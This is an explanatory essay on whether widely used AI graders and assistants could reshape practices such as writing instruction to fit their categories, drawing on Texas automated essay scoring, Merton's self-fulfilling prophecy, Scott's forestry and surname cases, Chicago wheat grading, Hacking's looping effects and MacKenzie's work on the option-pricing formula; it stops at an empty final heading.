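# Could widely deployed AI reshape human practices to fit its own categories?

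## What would it mean for an AI's categories to reshape a practice?

Every artificial intelligence (AI) system that grades, screens, recommends or advises uses a category scheme, which is a set of categories that draws some distinctions and ignores others. Computer scientists often call this an ontology. When many people depend on the same system, they may change what they do until the scheme fits them, and data gathered afterwards will then seem to confirm it. Sociologists described versions of this process in banks and labour unions in the 1940s. A single company's systems can now reach much of the world's population, as OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. The worry is about practices, which are activities that people carry on together with shared standards for doing them well, such as teaching, nursing or hiring.

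Suppose most schools in a country use an essay grader that scores essays on length, tidy paragraphs, linking words and correct spelling, but not on whether an argument holds together or a story is worth reading. In the first year, students learn what earns marks and supply it, while privately thinking some of it silly. After a few years, teachers plan their lessons around the same features and drop exercises that trained other abilities. A generation later, people who learned to write in those lessons are teaching, and when they call a piece of writing good, they mean that it has the features the grader scores.

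The story contains three levels of effect. In outward conformity, people change what they show the system but keep their own standards. In a changed practice, teachers organise the work itself differently, though they can still say that the essays have got worse. In a changed concept, nobody makes that complaint, because "worse" now means "scores lower". A rough way to tell these apart is to imagine switching the grader off. Students who were only conforming would go back to writing as they liked within weeks. A changed practice would last for years in textbooks and teacher training, but people who disliked it would have a reason to undo it. If the concept had changed too, hardly anyone would see a need for change.

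### A precedent in American schools

The example is invented, but parts of it have happened with human scorers. In *How State Assessments Lead to Vacuous Thinking and Writing*, Hillocks (2003) compared the compulsory writing tests of five American states. Illinois gave students 40 minutes to write an argument on a topic without giving them any information about it, and Texas used similar prompts but allowed more time. Kentucky collected a portfolio of pieces that students wrote over a year or more, and New York supplied texts to write about. Of the teachers interviewed, 72% in Illinois and nearly 55% in Texas concentrated on formulaic writing, chiefly the five-paragraph theme (an introduction, three paragraphs of reasons and a conclusion). Only 6% in Kentucky and 5% in New York mentioned teaching any such formula. One elementary school principal said the staff were considering starting in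 kindergarten, by teaching children to say that they had three reasons for something.

This is fairly good evidence of a changed practice, but the study compares states with each other, not over time, so some of the gap may be older than the tests. Tim Newfields, reviewing Hillocks's book on the same study in the language-testing newsletter Shiken (*Book Review*, 2006), complained that it gave percentages without sample sizes. He also thought its account of how tests affect teaching was too simple, since teachers are often slow to change anything. Hillocks's *Research in Writing, Secondary School, 1984-2003* (2006) does give rough sample sizes of over sixty teachers and over twenty administrators or supervisors in each state.

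There is less evidence of a changed concept. *Testing the Tests*, another review of the book, credits Hillocks with showing how each test "shapes the concept of 'good writing'" in its state. The interviews support a weaker claim. In Texas, 61% of the teachers thought the state's test supported a desirable writing programme and 24% thought it did not. Hillocks adds that few teachers had advanced training in writing and that they largely accepted the state's standards. But teachers may approve of a test because it matches what they already believed, and ruling this out would have required asking the same teachers before the test was introduced.

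Texas has since introduced automated scoring for its state test, STAAR, which includes many written answers. A scoring engine marks these first, and people score at least a quarter of them, according to the Texas Education Agency. One critic, terryu, argues in *Writing Instruction* that this makes the five-paragraph essay what must count as effective writing. That is an opinion about the direction of change, and newer graders may be less crude than terryu assumes. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a scoring system built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Padding an answer with meaningless text did not inflate its score, repeating text generally lowered it, and spelling errors had a noticeable effect only when more than 30% of characters were wrong. The study tested only one system, which scored answers for particular competencies,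 not for prose. Surface tricks would work less well on such a grader, but it still scores by a set of categories, and students could still learn to write to fit them.

### Where a system's categories sit

A deployed system can have categories in its output labels, its written rules and its learned representations, and the Texas engine has all three. The labels are the most visible, and here they are the score points that a student's answer can receive. The written rules are the rubrics, in which the agency sets out its criteria for each score. The representations are the least visible. They are internal numerical patterns, acquired in training, that lead the engine to treat some answers as alike and others as different. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that, to build the engine, the agency gathered 3,000 answers that had been through two rounds of human scoring, and the engine learned from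 them which characteristics go with which score. In a chatbot, the labels are harder to spot because they are the options and terms in which it frames its advice. The written rules are the developer's policies on how it should behave, and the learned representations come from a vastly larger body of text.

The three need not agree. Hillocks found a mismatch even when people did all the scoring. The Texas guide praised a top-rated essay for its "convincing evidence", but Hillocks checked each claim and found only one piece of evidence, the writer's remark that it is easy to forget schoolwork over a summer. An engine trained on essays scored this way would learn the category the scorers actually used, while the word "evidence" stayed in the rubric. A parent or teacher can read the rubric and see the score, but can't read the learned distinctions that determine it.

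### The loop, step by step

An AI's categories could reshape a practice through a loop. The system sorts people or their work, the sorting has consequences, people adapt, and new data reflect the adaptation. The loop can fail at any of these steps.

For the sorting to matter, the system's distinctions have to differ from those practitioners already draw. A grader that agreed with good teachers about everything would change nothing. The system also has to cover a large share of cases, since several graders with different blind spots would pull students in different directions. Texas uses one engine for the whole state, and its scoring may spread beyond the test. *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026), a press release in EdTech Chronicle, promotes a commercial grader as coming within one point of the official score on 98.3% of 1,764 answers. The company says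 more than 100,000 teachers use its products. A teacher who marks ordinary coursework with a tool like this brings the state's distinctions into lessons unrelated to the test.

An AI's output has consequences only if somebody relies on it. According to *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, a philosophical analysis, somebody has to treat a prediction as credible and somebody has to use it. The credibility need not come from evidence. People also rely on a prediction because their institution built its procedure around one, because others rely on it, or because it is the only one available. In Texas, people pay attention to scores because the stakes are high. Small differences in scoring can decide whether a student passes or how a school is rated, as Seamon (2026) reports in *Making the Grade*.

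People adapt to a system's categories only if they know or can guess what earns the better label, and if producing it is easier than avoiding or disputing the system. Public criteria make this more likely. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes prompting a language model to write for each dimension of a published rubric, and notes that students could in principle do the same. Schools can also dispute scores. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that thousands of reading results improved after people rescored them. While appeals succeed at that rate, a school has somewhat less reason to teach students to write for the scoring engine.

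The feedback loop is complete when the people who run the system retrain or validate it on data from a population that has already adapted to it. Suppose Texas officials drew a new sample of 3,000 answers from students whose teachers had taught to the engine. The engine would probably fit these answers better than it fit the old ones, and the gain in accuracy would look like an improvement in judging writing. If the officials kept the old sample, the engine would stay the same and only the teachers and students would change. Machine-learning researchers use the term performative prediction for the general case, in which deploying a model alters the data it later receives. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews the field.

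### Merton's bank

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, is the classic account of beliefs that are false at the outset but lead people to act in ways that make them true. In Merton's parable, a rumour spreads in 1932 that the Last National Bank, a sound institution, is insolvent. Some depositors queue to withdraw their money, others take alarm and join them, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. The result is what Merton called a "reign of error", since whoever spread the rumour can cite the failure as proof. Predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, don't affect its orbit. Merton also described prophecies that defeat themselves because people respond to them.

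In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) defines the idea in three steps: X believes that Y is p; X therefore does b; and because X did b, Y becomes p. In a bank run, the first two steps repeat, as each withdrawal gives the next depositor more reason to believe that the bank will fail. Biggs also requires that Y would have turned out differently had X believed something else, and that at least some of the people involved get the causes the wrong way round, thinking that their belief merely followed the facts. Confirmation bias does not qualify, because X only sees what X expects and Y stays the same. Conventions do not qualify either, because people understand what sustains them. British drivers, for example, know that they keep left because other British drivers do.

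That requirement of a mistake about causes helps clarify the essay grader example. Students who merely conform know why they write as they do, so they are more like the British drivers than Merton's depositors. The mistake comes later, when teachers take rising scores as a sign that writing has improved and that the grader's standard for good writing was correct all along.

In the bank run, a prediction changed an outcome, but "insolvent" meant the same thing before and after the run. People also agreed throughout on what a strikebreaker was in Merton's main example from American life. White unionists excluded Black workers because they saw them as strikebreakers. Shut out of unions and most jobs, many of those workers then took the jobs of strikers. Where unions later admitted them, Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared.

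A category can also change which outcomes are possible. The Texas scoring guide that Hillocks examined ranked the reasons in an essay from "bare" to "fully elaborated". Once that scale existed, students could fall short of a fully elaborated reason, and schools could teach students to produce one and count how many did. The scale was not a prediction, so no event could have shown it to be false. Qualities for which the guide had no level, such as an honest change of mind halfway through an argument, became harder to reward. The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for cases where people change in response to how others classify them and the classification then has to change as well. Cosmos Institute's *Making and Breaking Human Kinds* extends this idea to AI agents.

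One grader can have both kinds of influence. If a teacher sees a low predicted score and sets a student easier work, and the student then learns less, the prediction has changed an outcome. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* distinguishes this from a case in which a teacher who expects a student to succeed marks more generously, which changes the grade but not the work. A changed concept resembles the generous marking, except that it affects how every essay is judged and also influences the people who might have noticed the change.

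### Bias and Goodhart's law

Biased error is a different fault. A biased grader systematically misjudges some essays, for instance by giving students who write in a regional dialect scores that are too low. People can call this an error only if they hold a standard of good writing that the grader has not altered. Texas still has people who can disagree with the engine, as the scores that improved on rescoring show. Schools chose which answers to send back, though, so those improvements are weak evidence of the engine's overall accuracy. If the next generation of human scorers had learned to write for the engine, they would tend to confirm its scores, and rescoring would change few of them. The philosophical analysis calls mistakes that a self-fulfilling prediction hides in this way "errors without error signals".

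Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure used as a target stops measuring well. Long essays may once have come from students with a lot to say, but after everyone learns to pad, readers can infer little about a writer from length. Essays by language models give some idea of the end result. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, re-examined a small study in which three readers scored six student essays and 24 machine-written ones on a 100-point Korean rubric. The machine-written essays averaged 18.35 points more, and spelling norms and suitable register accounted for 44.7% of the gap. All 72 ratings of the machine-written essays' spelling were at the maximum, so the spelling criterion no longer separates better from worse among essays like these.

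Goodhart's law rests on the assumption that people still want what the measure used to track. Under outward conformity they do, and often under a changed practice as well. A teacher who drills the five-paragraph theme, for example, may regret it. With a changed concept, scores and human judgments agree again because the judgments have moved toward the scores, and a study comparing the grader with teachers would find the grader more accurate than before. To detect the shift, a researcher would need essays from before the grader arrived and a record of what readers thought of them at the time.

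## How did earlier standards remake the things they measured?

Records survive from before and after some older standards were introduced, so historians know roughly how German forests, Turkish names and Midwestern wheat changed when officials and merchants sorted them into standard kinds. In the best-known account of such changes, *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott (1998) argues that states have tried to make land and people legible, that is, arranged so that a distant authority can read, count and compare them.

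### Why states simplified

In eighteenth-century France, a *pinte* was 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres in the village of Précy-sous-Thil. French farmers described a field by the days it took to work, and Irish families spoke of a "farm of one cow". These measures were useful locally, since a family could not tell from a figure in acres whether a farm would feed them. But officials in a capital could not add them up or compare them, which is partly why the French crown taxed very unevenly. The historian James Collins found that no community paid more than a third of what it owed under the main land tax.

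Scott does not blame officials for simplifying, since all analysis requires some abstraction. Until the nineteenth century they mostly wanted taxes, soldiers and political control, and a rough description was enough for that. He is interested in how officials, backed by records, courts and ultimately force, could then alter the land or the people to match the description.

Scott uses the term "high modernism" to mean great confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific principles. *Scott's social imagination* (2010), an essay on the book, describes it as a framework that guided agricultural specialists, city planners and revolutionaries in the twentieth century. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) presents Scott as an opponent of authoritarianism, not of science, because the disasters came when this confidence was combined with the power of a modern state. Standards can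 also remake things without such ambition, as they did when the Chicago merchants graded wheat only to store and sell it more cheaply.

### The forest that matched the tables

Scott's model case is scientific forestry, which developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. Wood was becoming scarce, and rulers depended on the revenue from it. Foresters had been dividing each forest into equal plots, one for each year the trees took to grow, and felling one plot a year. But the most valuable trees were unevenly spread, so yields varied from year to year and treasuries could not plan around them.

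Johann Gottlieb Beckmann tried counting the trees in a sample plot. His assistants walked through it side by side, carrying nails in five colours for five sizes of tree, and tagged every tree with the matching nail. Each assistant had started with a known number of nails, so subtracting the leftovers gave the number of trees of each size. Mathematicians then used the formula for the volume of a cone to calculate how much saleable wood a standard tree, or *Normalbaum*, of each size contained, and checked their answers against real trees. Foresters could now estimate the timber in a forest by multiplying the number of trees in each size class by the volume of its standard tree and adding up the results. They could also estimate future harvests, using tables of size and age under normal growth.

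Foresters then began to create forests that were easier to count. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large areas at the same time in straight rows. Norway spruce or Scotch pine largely replaced the old forests, which had been about three-quarters broadleaf. Henry Lowood, whom Scott quotes, wrote that this "transformed the Normalbaum from abstraction to reality". Foresters could now forecast yields much better without having learned anything more about oak or beech.

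The foresters' tables covered only wood for sale. They left out the leaves that villagers fed to animals, the fruit, the twigs for fencing, and the bark for tanning and medicine. They also left out grazing, hunting and charcoal-making. The undergrowth, fungi, insects and birds were missing too, though they helped to form the soil, a process that people barely understood.

Peasants lost out as soon as the new plantations replaced the woods they used. The damage to the soil took about a century to become clear. The first crop of spruce, which could take eighty years to mature, reversed the decline in the wood supply, raised the return on forest land and shortened the time between harvests. Foresters had first seen spruce as a way to restore exhausted mixed woods, but after these profits they made little effort to return to mixed planting.

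Later crops did worse than the first. Scott quotes the forestry writer Richard Plochmann, who put the loss at 20 to 30% of production over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first crop had apparently depended on soil that the old forest had built up. By clearing away dead wood and undergrowth, foresters had removed much of the material that would have renewed that soil. Stands of a single species and age were also more vulnerable to storms and to pests that specialised in that species.

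Plochmann's figure compares later spruce with earlier spruce, so it does not show whether the plantations ever produced less timber than the depleted woods they replaced. Foresters could still detect the decline because it affected the one thing they measured. The tables had never included the villagers' losses, so no harvest could have revealed them there.

The foresters' idea of a good forest changed too. Straight rows had made counting and felling easier, but neatness then became the visible sign of good management, and a guard whose section looked untidy could get into trouble. When the plantations began to fail, German foresters put up nesting boxes for birds and introduced ant colonies, which local schoolchildren looked after. But the foresters still planted these forests with a single species of conifer.

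### Fixed surnames

Taxpayers, unlike trees, can resist a classification by fleeing, evading or revolting, as Scott notes. Fixed surnames, for example, required people to cooperate. Neighbours in a Welsh village could identify a man from a name such as John ap Thomas ap William because they knew his father and grandfather. The name was much less useful to a court that knew neither, and one court made a man with such a name take the name of his village.

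Governments imposed hereditary surnames on people who did not have them, but they did not invent the custom. *Family Names*, a survey of surname history, describes how European nicknames and names from places or occupations gradually became fixed within families, mostly between the twelfth and fourteenth centuries. Farrell (2007), in *Trees, flowers, mountains, stones*, quotes Scott's example of a later government mandate, a Napoleonic decree of 1808 that required Jews without fixed surnames to choose one or have one assigned.

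Turkey standardized the names of its whole population. Most families in the Ottoman Empire had not used surnames, which caused confusion in birth records and made conscription harder. On 21 June 1934 the Turkish parliament passed a law requiring every citizen to have one, and gave people two years to comply. Surnames could not refer to a military rank, a tribe or a foreign people, or have endings such as the Armenian *-yan*, the Greek *-pulos* and the Slavic *-of*. Registrars could refuse a name, and the authorities approved a list of 5,500 to choose from.

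*To Call a Turk a Turk* (Szurek, 2013) describes how Turkey's leaders imported the European naming system and had people choose from a stock of names selected for their origins and meanings. This made it easier for a distant office to tell citizens apart, but it also made the population look more uniformly Turkish on paper than it was. The ban on foreign names was officially meant to "erase difference, which does not exist in reality". Anyone who later checked that claim against the register would have found fewer non-Turkish names as evidence against it.

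It is less clear how far the new names changed how people saw themselves, and Szurek deliberately leaves that question aside. Some rural families used an official surname with the state and a local one among neighbours. Others kept an old meaning in an approved form. The surname *Tanrıkulu*, for instance, means "slave of God" in Turkish, as Abdallah does in Arabic. These people conformed outwardly, much like students who write to a grader's standards while thinking them silly. Szurek adds that officials reworded the ban in a later version of the regulations, which suggests the law was less assimilationist than it first appears, especially towards non-Muslims.

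### Wheat by the grade

In *Nature's Metropolis*, the historian William Cronon (1991) describes how merchants in Chicago came to trade grain by category. Before the 1850s, he explains, a farmer's wheat travelled in its own sacks. Buyers examined a sample and set a price, and the wheat belonged to the farmer or storekeeper who had shipped it until the final sale. A family in Illinois could have found its own wheat, still in the original sacks, in a warehouse in Manhattan.

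Railways and steam-powered grain elevators ended this arrangement. An elevator was a tall warehouse where buckets on a moving belt carried loose grain to the top and chutes directed it into bins. By 1857 Chicago had a dozen, with room for more than four million bushels. The machinery could not handle sacks, and a bin partly filled with one farmer's wheat wasted space. So the operators wanted to mix grain from many farms, but each load still had its own legal owner.

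In 1856 the Chicago Board of Trade, a private association of merchants, divided wheat into white winter, red winter and spring wheat, and set standards of quality for each. A farmer who delivered wheat now got a receipt, which anyone could exchange for the same amount of wheat of the same grade. But the categories were so broad that dirty wheat sold for about as much as clean wheat, and when prices collapsed in 1857, many farmers sent in dirty wheat or added oats and chaff to make it heavier. The Board responded by splitting spring wheat into ranked grades, and in 1858 it added a bottom grade called "Rejected". By 1860 it had ten grades of wheat and was training its own inspectors.

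The finer grades changed the wheat. Farmers had more reason to clean it, while elevator operators had a reason to mix good wheat with bad. In 1860, No. 1 spring wheat had to weigh more than 59 pounds a bushel and No. 2 between 56 and 59, and anything lighter was Rejected. Cronon imagines an operator with 1,000 bushels of No. 2 at 59 pounds a bushel and 1,000 bushels of Rejected at 55. Mixed, they average 57 pounds, so all 2,000 bushels count as No. 2. If No. 2 sells for ten cents a bushel more than Rejected, the operator has gained $100. As operators mixed more wheat, the wheat in each grade came closer to the lowest quality the grade allowed.

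Grades also let people trade wheat they had not seen. A dealer in New York could order 5,000 bushels of Chicago No. 2 spring by telegraph, without a sample. Traders could also sell futures contracts, which promised a fixed quantity of a grade on a later date, even before the wheat was harvested. The Chicago Tribune estimated in 1875 that the city's trade in actual grain was worth about $200 million and its trade in futures about $2 billion.

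Sometimes the grade mattered more than the quality of the grain. In June 1868 a group of speculators bought up most of the No. 2 spring wheat, along with contracts for its delivery at the end of the month. Traders who had promised to deliver No. 2 then had to pay the group very high prices for it. No. 2 became more expensive than the better No. 1, and some desperate traders bought No. 1 and had it graded down. No. 2 sold for $2.20 a bushel five minutes before the contracts expired on 30 June, but nobody would pay $1.85 for it five minutes after.

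Farmers still seem to have believed that some No. 2 wheat was better than the rest. They complained for years that mixing robbed them of the value of better grain, a complaint that depended on their having kept their own idea of quality. Their protests helped bring about laws in 1870 and 1871 that restricted the mixing of grades and transferred inspection from the Board to the state of Illinois, but otherwise left the grading system much as it was.

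### What made the standards stick

The Board of Trade had little power at first. In the early 1850s its members could not agree whether a bushel of shelled corn should weigh 56 or 60 pounds, and merchants used both, with two sets of prices. Over nine days in July 1851, four of the Board's daily meetings drew one member each and another four drew nobody, even though the Board offered free refreshments. The Board could set rules for the whole market only after European demand rose during the Crimean War and so many traders came to its rooms that every serious grain merchant had to be there.

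A standard remakes things only when some authority or market rewards people for conforming. A bushel of Chicago wheat just over the minimum weight for the No. 2 grade could fetch ten cents more than one just under it. In Germany, the treasury wanted predictable revenue and timber merchants wanted logs of uniform size, so a forester who planted spruce in rows pleased both.

Staying outside the scheme also has to put people at a disadvantage. St. Louis, Chicago's main rival, kept using sacks, and its grain cost six to eight cents a bushel more to handle, plus the price of the sacks. Individual farmers had even less choice, because each railway delivered grain only to particular elevators. In rural Turkey, by contrast, a family that seldom dealt with officials could keep using its local name with little trouble.

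Finally, people build equipment, training and contracts around the standard. Chicago's elevators were designed to store different farmers' grain together, banks lent money against receipts for graded wheat, and buyers in other cities relied on the inspectors. German-style forestry schools trained foresters from many countries, and work crews learned written rules that suited uniform stands. All this made switching to another standard expensive, even for people who saw the faults of the existing one.

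The Texas essay grader has state authority behind it, and its scores can affect a school's rating. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't usually have such backing, so its categories would be more likely to spread as Chicago's grain grades did, by making the alternatives slower or more expensive. The comparison is imperfect, though. Elevators needed grades because they could not keep thousands of small loads apart, but an AI system may be able to consider each case separately.

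### Gains, and the limits of Scott's account

These standards also did a lot of good. Moving a bushel from a railway car to a ship in Chicago cost half a cent, and farmers could sell grain all year round. Fixed surnames can help citizens as well as tax collectors, since people who must prove their age, parentage or right to vote need a record that clearly refers to them. Public health benefits too, since vaccination programmes need an authority that can reach a whole population and record whom it has reached.

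Some critics think Scott gives such gains too little weight. Ulf Zimmermann, reviewing the book in 1998, stressed that many of the projects replaced even worse social orders and that some improved public health, though he added that Scott acknowledges this. Russell Hardin disputed one of Scott's main examples, arguing that collective farming failed because of poor incentives, not planners' neglect of local knowledge. David Laitin objected to Scott's method. He argued that it is too easy to pick confirming cases from the whole historical record, and that Scott makes little attempt to weigh the others. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to generalise, because we cannot learn how often standards fail to remake things by studying only those that succeeded.

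Scott may also overstate the influence of states. The *Editorial Foreword* to a journal issue sums up a paper he wrote with John Tehranian and Jeremy Mathias as showing that state-making and state naming practices "march together". But surnames had become hereditary in much of Europe long before governments required them, and Chicago's merchants graded wheat for about fifteen years before Illinois took over inspection.

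Scott's book contains a partial reply. He says that foresters never fully achieved the forest they had planned, because of storms, fires and insects, and because people living nearby went on grazing animals and taking firewood. State categories, he says, similarly changed society but never made it fit them exactly. In a passage that Eliason quotes in notes on the book, Scott says that large-scale capitalism imposes uniformity just as much as states do, except that "for capitalists, simplification must pay". A company might therefore drop a bad scheme sooner than a government would, but only if the losses show up in time. The spruce plantations paid very well at first, and their failings became obvious only after foresters had planted the second crop.

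## When do classifications of people and markets make themselves true?

A patient can learn of a diagnosis, and a trader can learn what price a formula gives, whereas a spruce tree could not learn that foresters had sorted it into a size class. Ian Hacking, who described the looping effect, called people "moving targets" because they can change in response to a description, which may then no longer fit them.

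### A diagnosis that changed its patients

Hacking's fullest example was multiple personality, a psychiatric diagnosis for people who seem to switch between separate identities. He discussed it in *Rewriting the Soul* (1995) and more briefly in the essay *Making Up People* (2006). Doctors had described such patients in the nineteenth century and then largely forgotten them. Around 1970 a few American psychiatrists began making the diagnosis again, and a bestselling book and a television film showed the public what such a patient was like. More people who were unhappy then developed the symptoms. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within about a decade the average was 17. Therapists came to expect many personalities and encouraged patients to reveal more, and having many became part of the standard description.

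Hacking thought the patients were sincere and their distress was real, but that the diagnosis gave it a form an unhappy person in 1955 would not have known. Psychiatrists who believed in the diagnosis thought instead that doctors had become better at recognising a condition they used to miss. That could account for the growing number of patients, but it doesn't so easily explain why each patient had more personalities than before.

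A classroom experiment gives cleaner evidence that a label can change people. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson (1968) told teachers at an elementary school that a test could identify children about to "bloom" intellectually. They then named about 20% of the pupils, whom they had picked at random. Eight months later, the named children had gained more in IQ than the rest. Since the labels were random, the likely cause was how teachers treated the children. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) uses this as its main example, but cites a later review that cautions against overstating the size of such effects.

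Hacking contrasted "interactive" kinds, such as multiple personality, with "indifferent" kinds, such as quarks, which are the same whatever physicists call them. Critics replied that microbes also change after doctors classify them as dangerous, because antibiotics leave the resistant ones to multiply. Hacking answered that microbes respond to what people do to them and are unaware of the classification. But nobody seems to have told the schoolchildren about their label either. The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi argued in *Interactive Kinds* (2010) that interactive kinds also exist outside the human world. Rachel Cooper argued in *Why Hacking Is Wrong about Human Kinds* (2004) that a human kind can be a natural kind despite feedback.

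The critics seem to be right that a classification can change its object even when the object is unaware of it. But people who know how they are classified can respond in more ways, since they can embrace the label, hide from it or campaign to change it. Beyer (2025) argues in *Social Construction in the Age of AI* that large language models now take part directly in loops around new categories such as "AI companion", because they produce classifications as well as receive them.

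### MacKenzie's grades of performativity

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a similar process in financial markets. He borrowed the term "performative" from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for utterances that do something instead of reporting something, such as "I apologise". In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), MacKenzie asks whether economic theories can also do things, and he distinguishes several grades of performativity.

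In generic performativity, the weakest grade, people such as traders or regulators use a theory. In effective performativity, their use of it affects what happens. This effect may make the world resemble the theory more closely, which MacKenzie calls Barnesian performativity after the sociologist Barry Barnes. One of Barnes's examples is a king who makes Robin Hood an outlaw by declaring him one. The effect may instead make the world resemble the theory less, which is counterperformativity.

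The last two are close to Merton's self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies. MacKenzie wanted separate terms partly because "prophecy" suggests something people believe. A model built into software or office procedures can affect a market even if the people using it doubt it or have never heard of it.

These distinctions help because "performative" easily becomes too broad. *MacKenzie's Engine* (Healy, 2006) points out that people "perform" every market in the uninteresting sense that markets consist of human actions. *How Performativity Works Across Disciplines* (Caliskan) describes a review of 3,532 works with the word in their titles and says the word had come to mean many things at once. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) applies MacKenzie's grades to machine learning and claims only that deployed systems reach "at least" the effective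 grade. For instance, when prosecutors use a score to prioritise cases, it changes which witnesses they interview, but the cases do not necessarily come to fit the score.

### The option formula

MacKenzie's main case is the formula Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973 for what a call option should cost. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price by a set date. Robert C. Merton, the son of the sociologist who described the bank run, supplied a more rigorous derivation of the formula.

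The argument starts from a hedge. When a share's price moves by a dollar, the price of an option on it moves by some fraction of a dollar. A trader who holds the option can borrow that fraction of a share and sell it, so that small gains on one side cancel small losses on the other. If the trader could keep adjusting the fraction continuously and without cost, the combination would carry no risk. It would then have to earn the same interest as a riskless loan, since otherwise people could make certain profits by trading against it. This condition leads to a single price for the option:

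C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

Here C is the price of the option, S the current share price, K the price at which the holder may buy, r the riskless interest rate and T the time left in years. σ is the volatility, a measure of how much the share price varies over a year, and N(d) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below d. Traders can look up every input except the volatility, which they have to estimate. If interest is zero and a $100 share has a volatility of 30%, the formula gives a price of $3.45 for a one-month option to buy it at $100.

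Traders can also run the formula backwards, from an option's market price to the volatility that would produce it, which they call the implied volatility. A share has only one volatility over a given period, so the key test of the formula was whether all options on the same share with the same expiry date had the same implied volatility, whatever their strike price K.

At first the formula fit market prices only roughly. MacKenzie's *An Equation and Its Worlds* (2003) recounts how Black and Scholes compared the formula with a New York broker's records and found systematic differences. After an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, Scholes's student Dan Galai found that prices there were initially even further from the formula. The formula also ignored trading costs, though commissions were high, and assumed that investors could buy shares entirely on credit, which American rules prohibited.

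Traders then began to use the formula. Black sold them sheets of theoretical prices, which helped them find two options on the same share with different implied volatilities. They sold the relatively expensive one and bought the other. As many traders did this, the two prices moved closer to what the formula implied. This trading reduced the discrepancies that the economist Mark Rubinstein was looking for when he tested the formula on Chicago prices, and he found a good fit for 1976 to 1978.

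The formula also helped make one of its own assumptions true. Professional traders called market makers could hedge their options entirely with borrowed money, as long as their hedges stayed close to the ratio the formula gave. The Chicago exchange's lawyer recalled that the formula ended complaints that options were gambling, which helped the market grow. Other assumptions became more realistic partly for separate reasons, such as cheaper technology and the political influence of free-market economists.

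The close fit ended with the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6% in a day. Since then, options with the same expiry date but different values of K have persistently had different implied volatilities, a pattern known as the volatility skew. Options that protect against a large fall in share prices have cost more than the formula implies.

MacKenzie uses this break to answer the objection that the formula was simply the correct way to price options and traders gradually learned it. If so, the fit should have lasted. One could reply that traders learned something new from the crash about how far prices can fall, but then the earlier agreement between prices and the formula would have rested partly on a shared mistake, which is close to what MacKenzie suspects.

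The formula may even have helped to cause the crash. Some investment funds used portfolio insurance, a technique based on option theory that was meant to limit their losses. It required them to sell as prices fell, and such sales could push prices down further. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* uses the crash as its main example of hedging that undermines the assumptions behind a model. In his earlier book, MacKenzie was more cautious and thought it impossible to determine how much portfolio insurance had contributed.

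Other evidence suggests that the formula had less effect than this story implies. Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, compared American option prices from 1873 to 1875 with prices from 2001 to 2004 and found many of the same patterns, including a skew, but the modern prices were lower overall for a given volatility. For a share with a volatility of 30%, Mixon estimates that the implied volatility of a one-month option fell from 54% in the 1870s to 36% on a modern exchange. For the $100 share, the formula converts those figures to prices of about $6.21 and $4.14. The gap between implied and actual volatility had narrowed as soon as the Chicago exchange opened, so Mixon attributes the change mainly to the exchange and to a lesser extent to the formula.

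Mixon's findings make it hard to believe that traders first learned to price options from the formula. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that traders using it made implied volatilities more uniform for about ten years, because Mixon's two main samples fall well outside that decade. Brisset rejects that claim too, arguing that the formula never became self-fulfilling. The case for effective performativity is strong, since traders and regulators plainly acted on the formula. Barnesian performativity is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one decade of prices, during which much else about the market was changing.

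### Law schools and their rankings

Traders could make money from the option formula, but many American law-school deans changed their schools to suit the rankings in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* even though they disliked them. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder describe how this happened in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and in the book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), which draws on more than 200 interviews with deans, other administrators and students.

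At the time of the first study, reputation surveys made up 40% of a school's score. Selectivity, which included students' marks on the law-school admission test, made up 25%, graduate employment 20%, and resources 15%. Schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test marks. Some put applicants with lower marks into part-time programmes, which the magazine left out when calculating a school's typical mark. Some gave their own unemployed graduates temporary work so they would count as employed. Schools also spent heavily on glossy brochures for the people who filled in the reputation surveys.

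The rankings could also create the differences they reported. Few lawyers or professors know much about every school on a long list, so a school's rank the previous year could influence how they rated its reputation. Applicants also used the rankings, even when schools' scores were very close. A school that slipped a few places by chance might therefore attract weaker applicants the next year, and then deserve its lower rank by the magazine's criteria.

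Deans complied because other people took the rankings seriously. Applicants chose schools by rank, employers and alumni paid attention to it, and university presidents could hold a dean responsible if it fell. If a school refused to send in its figures, the magazine would rank it anyway using estimates. A school that did nothing while its rivals improved their numbers would drop. The deans were like a depositor who knows that Merton's bank is sound but is still wise to withdraw the money because there is a queue outside.

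Interviews like these are good evidence of why deans acted as they did, but weaker evidence of how much legal education changed, since a school can alter its admissions and brochures without changing how it teaches law.

### Can a false theory make itself true?

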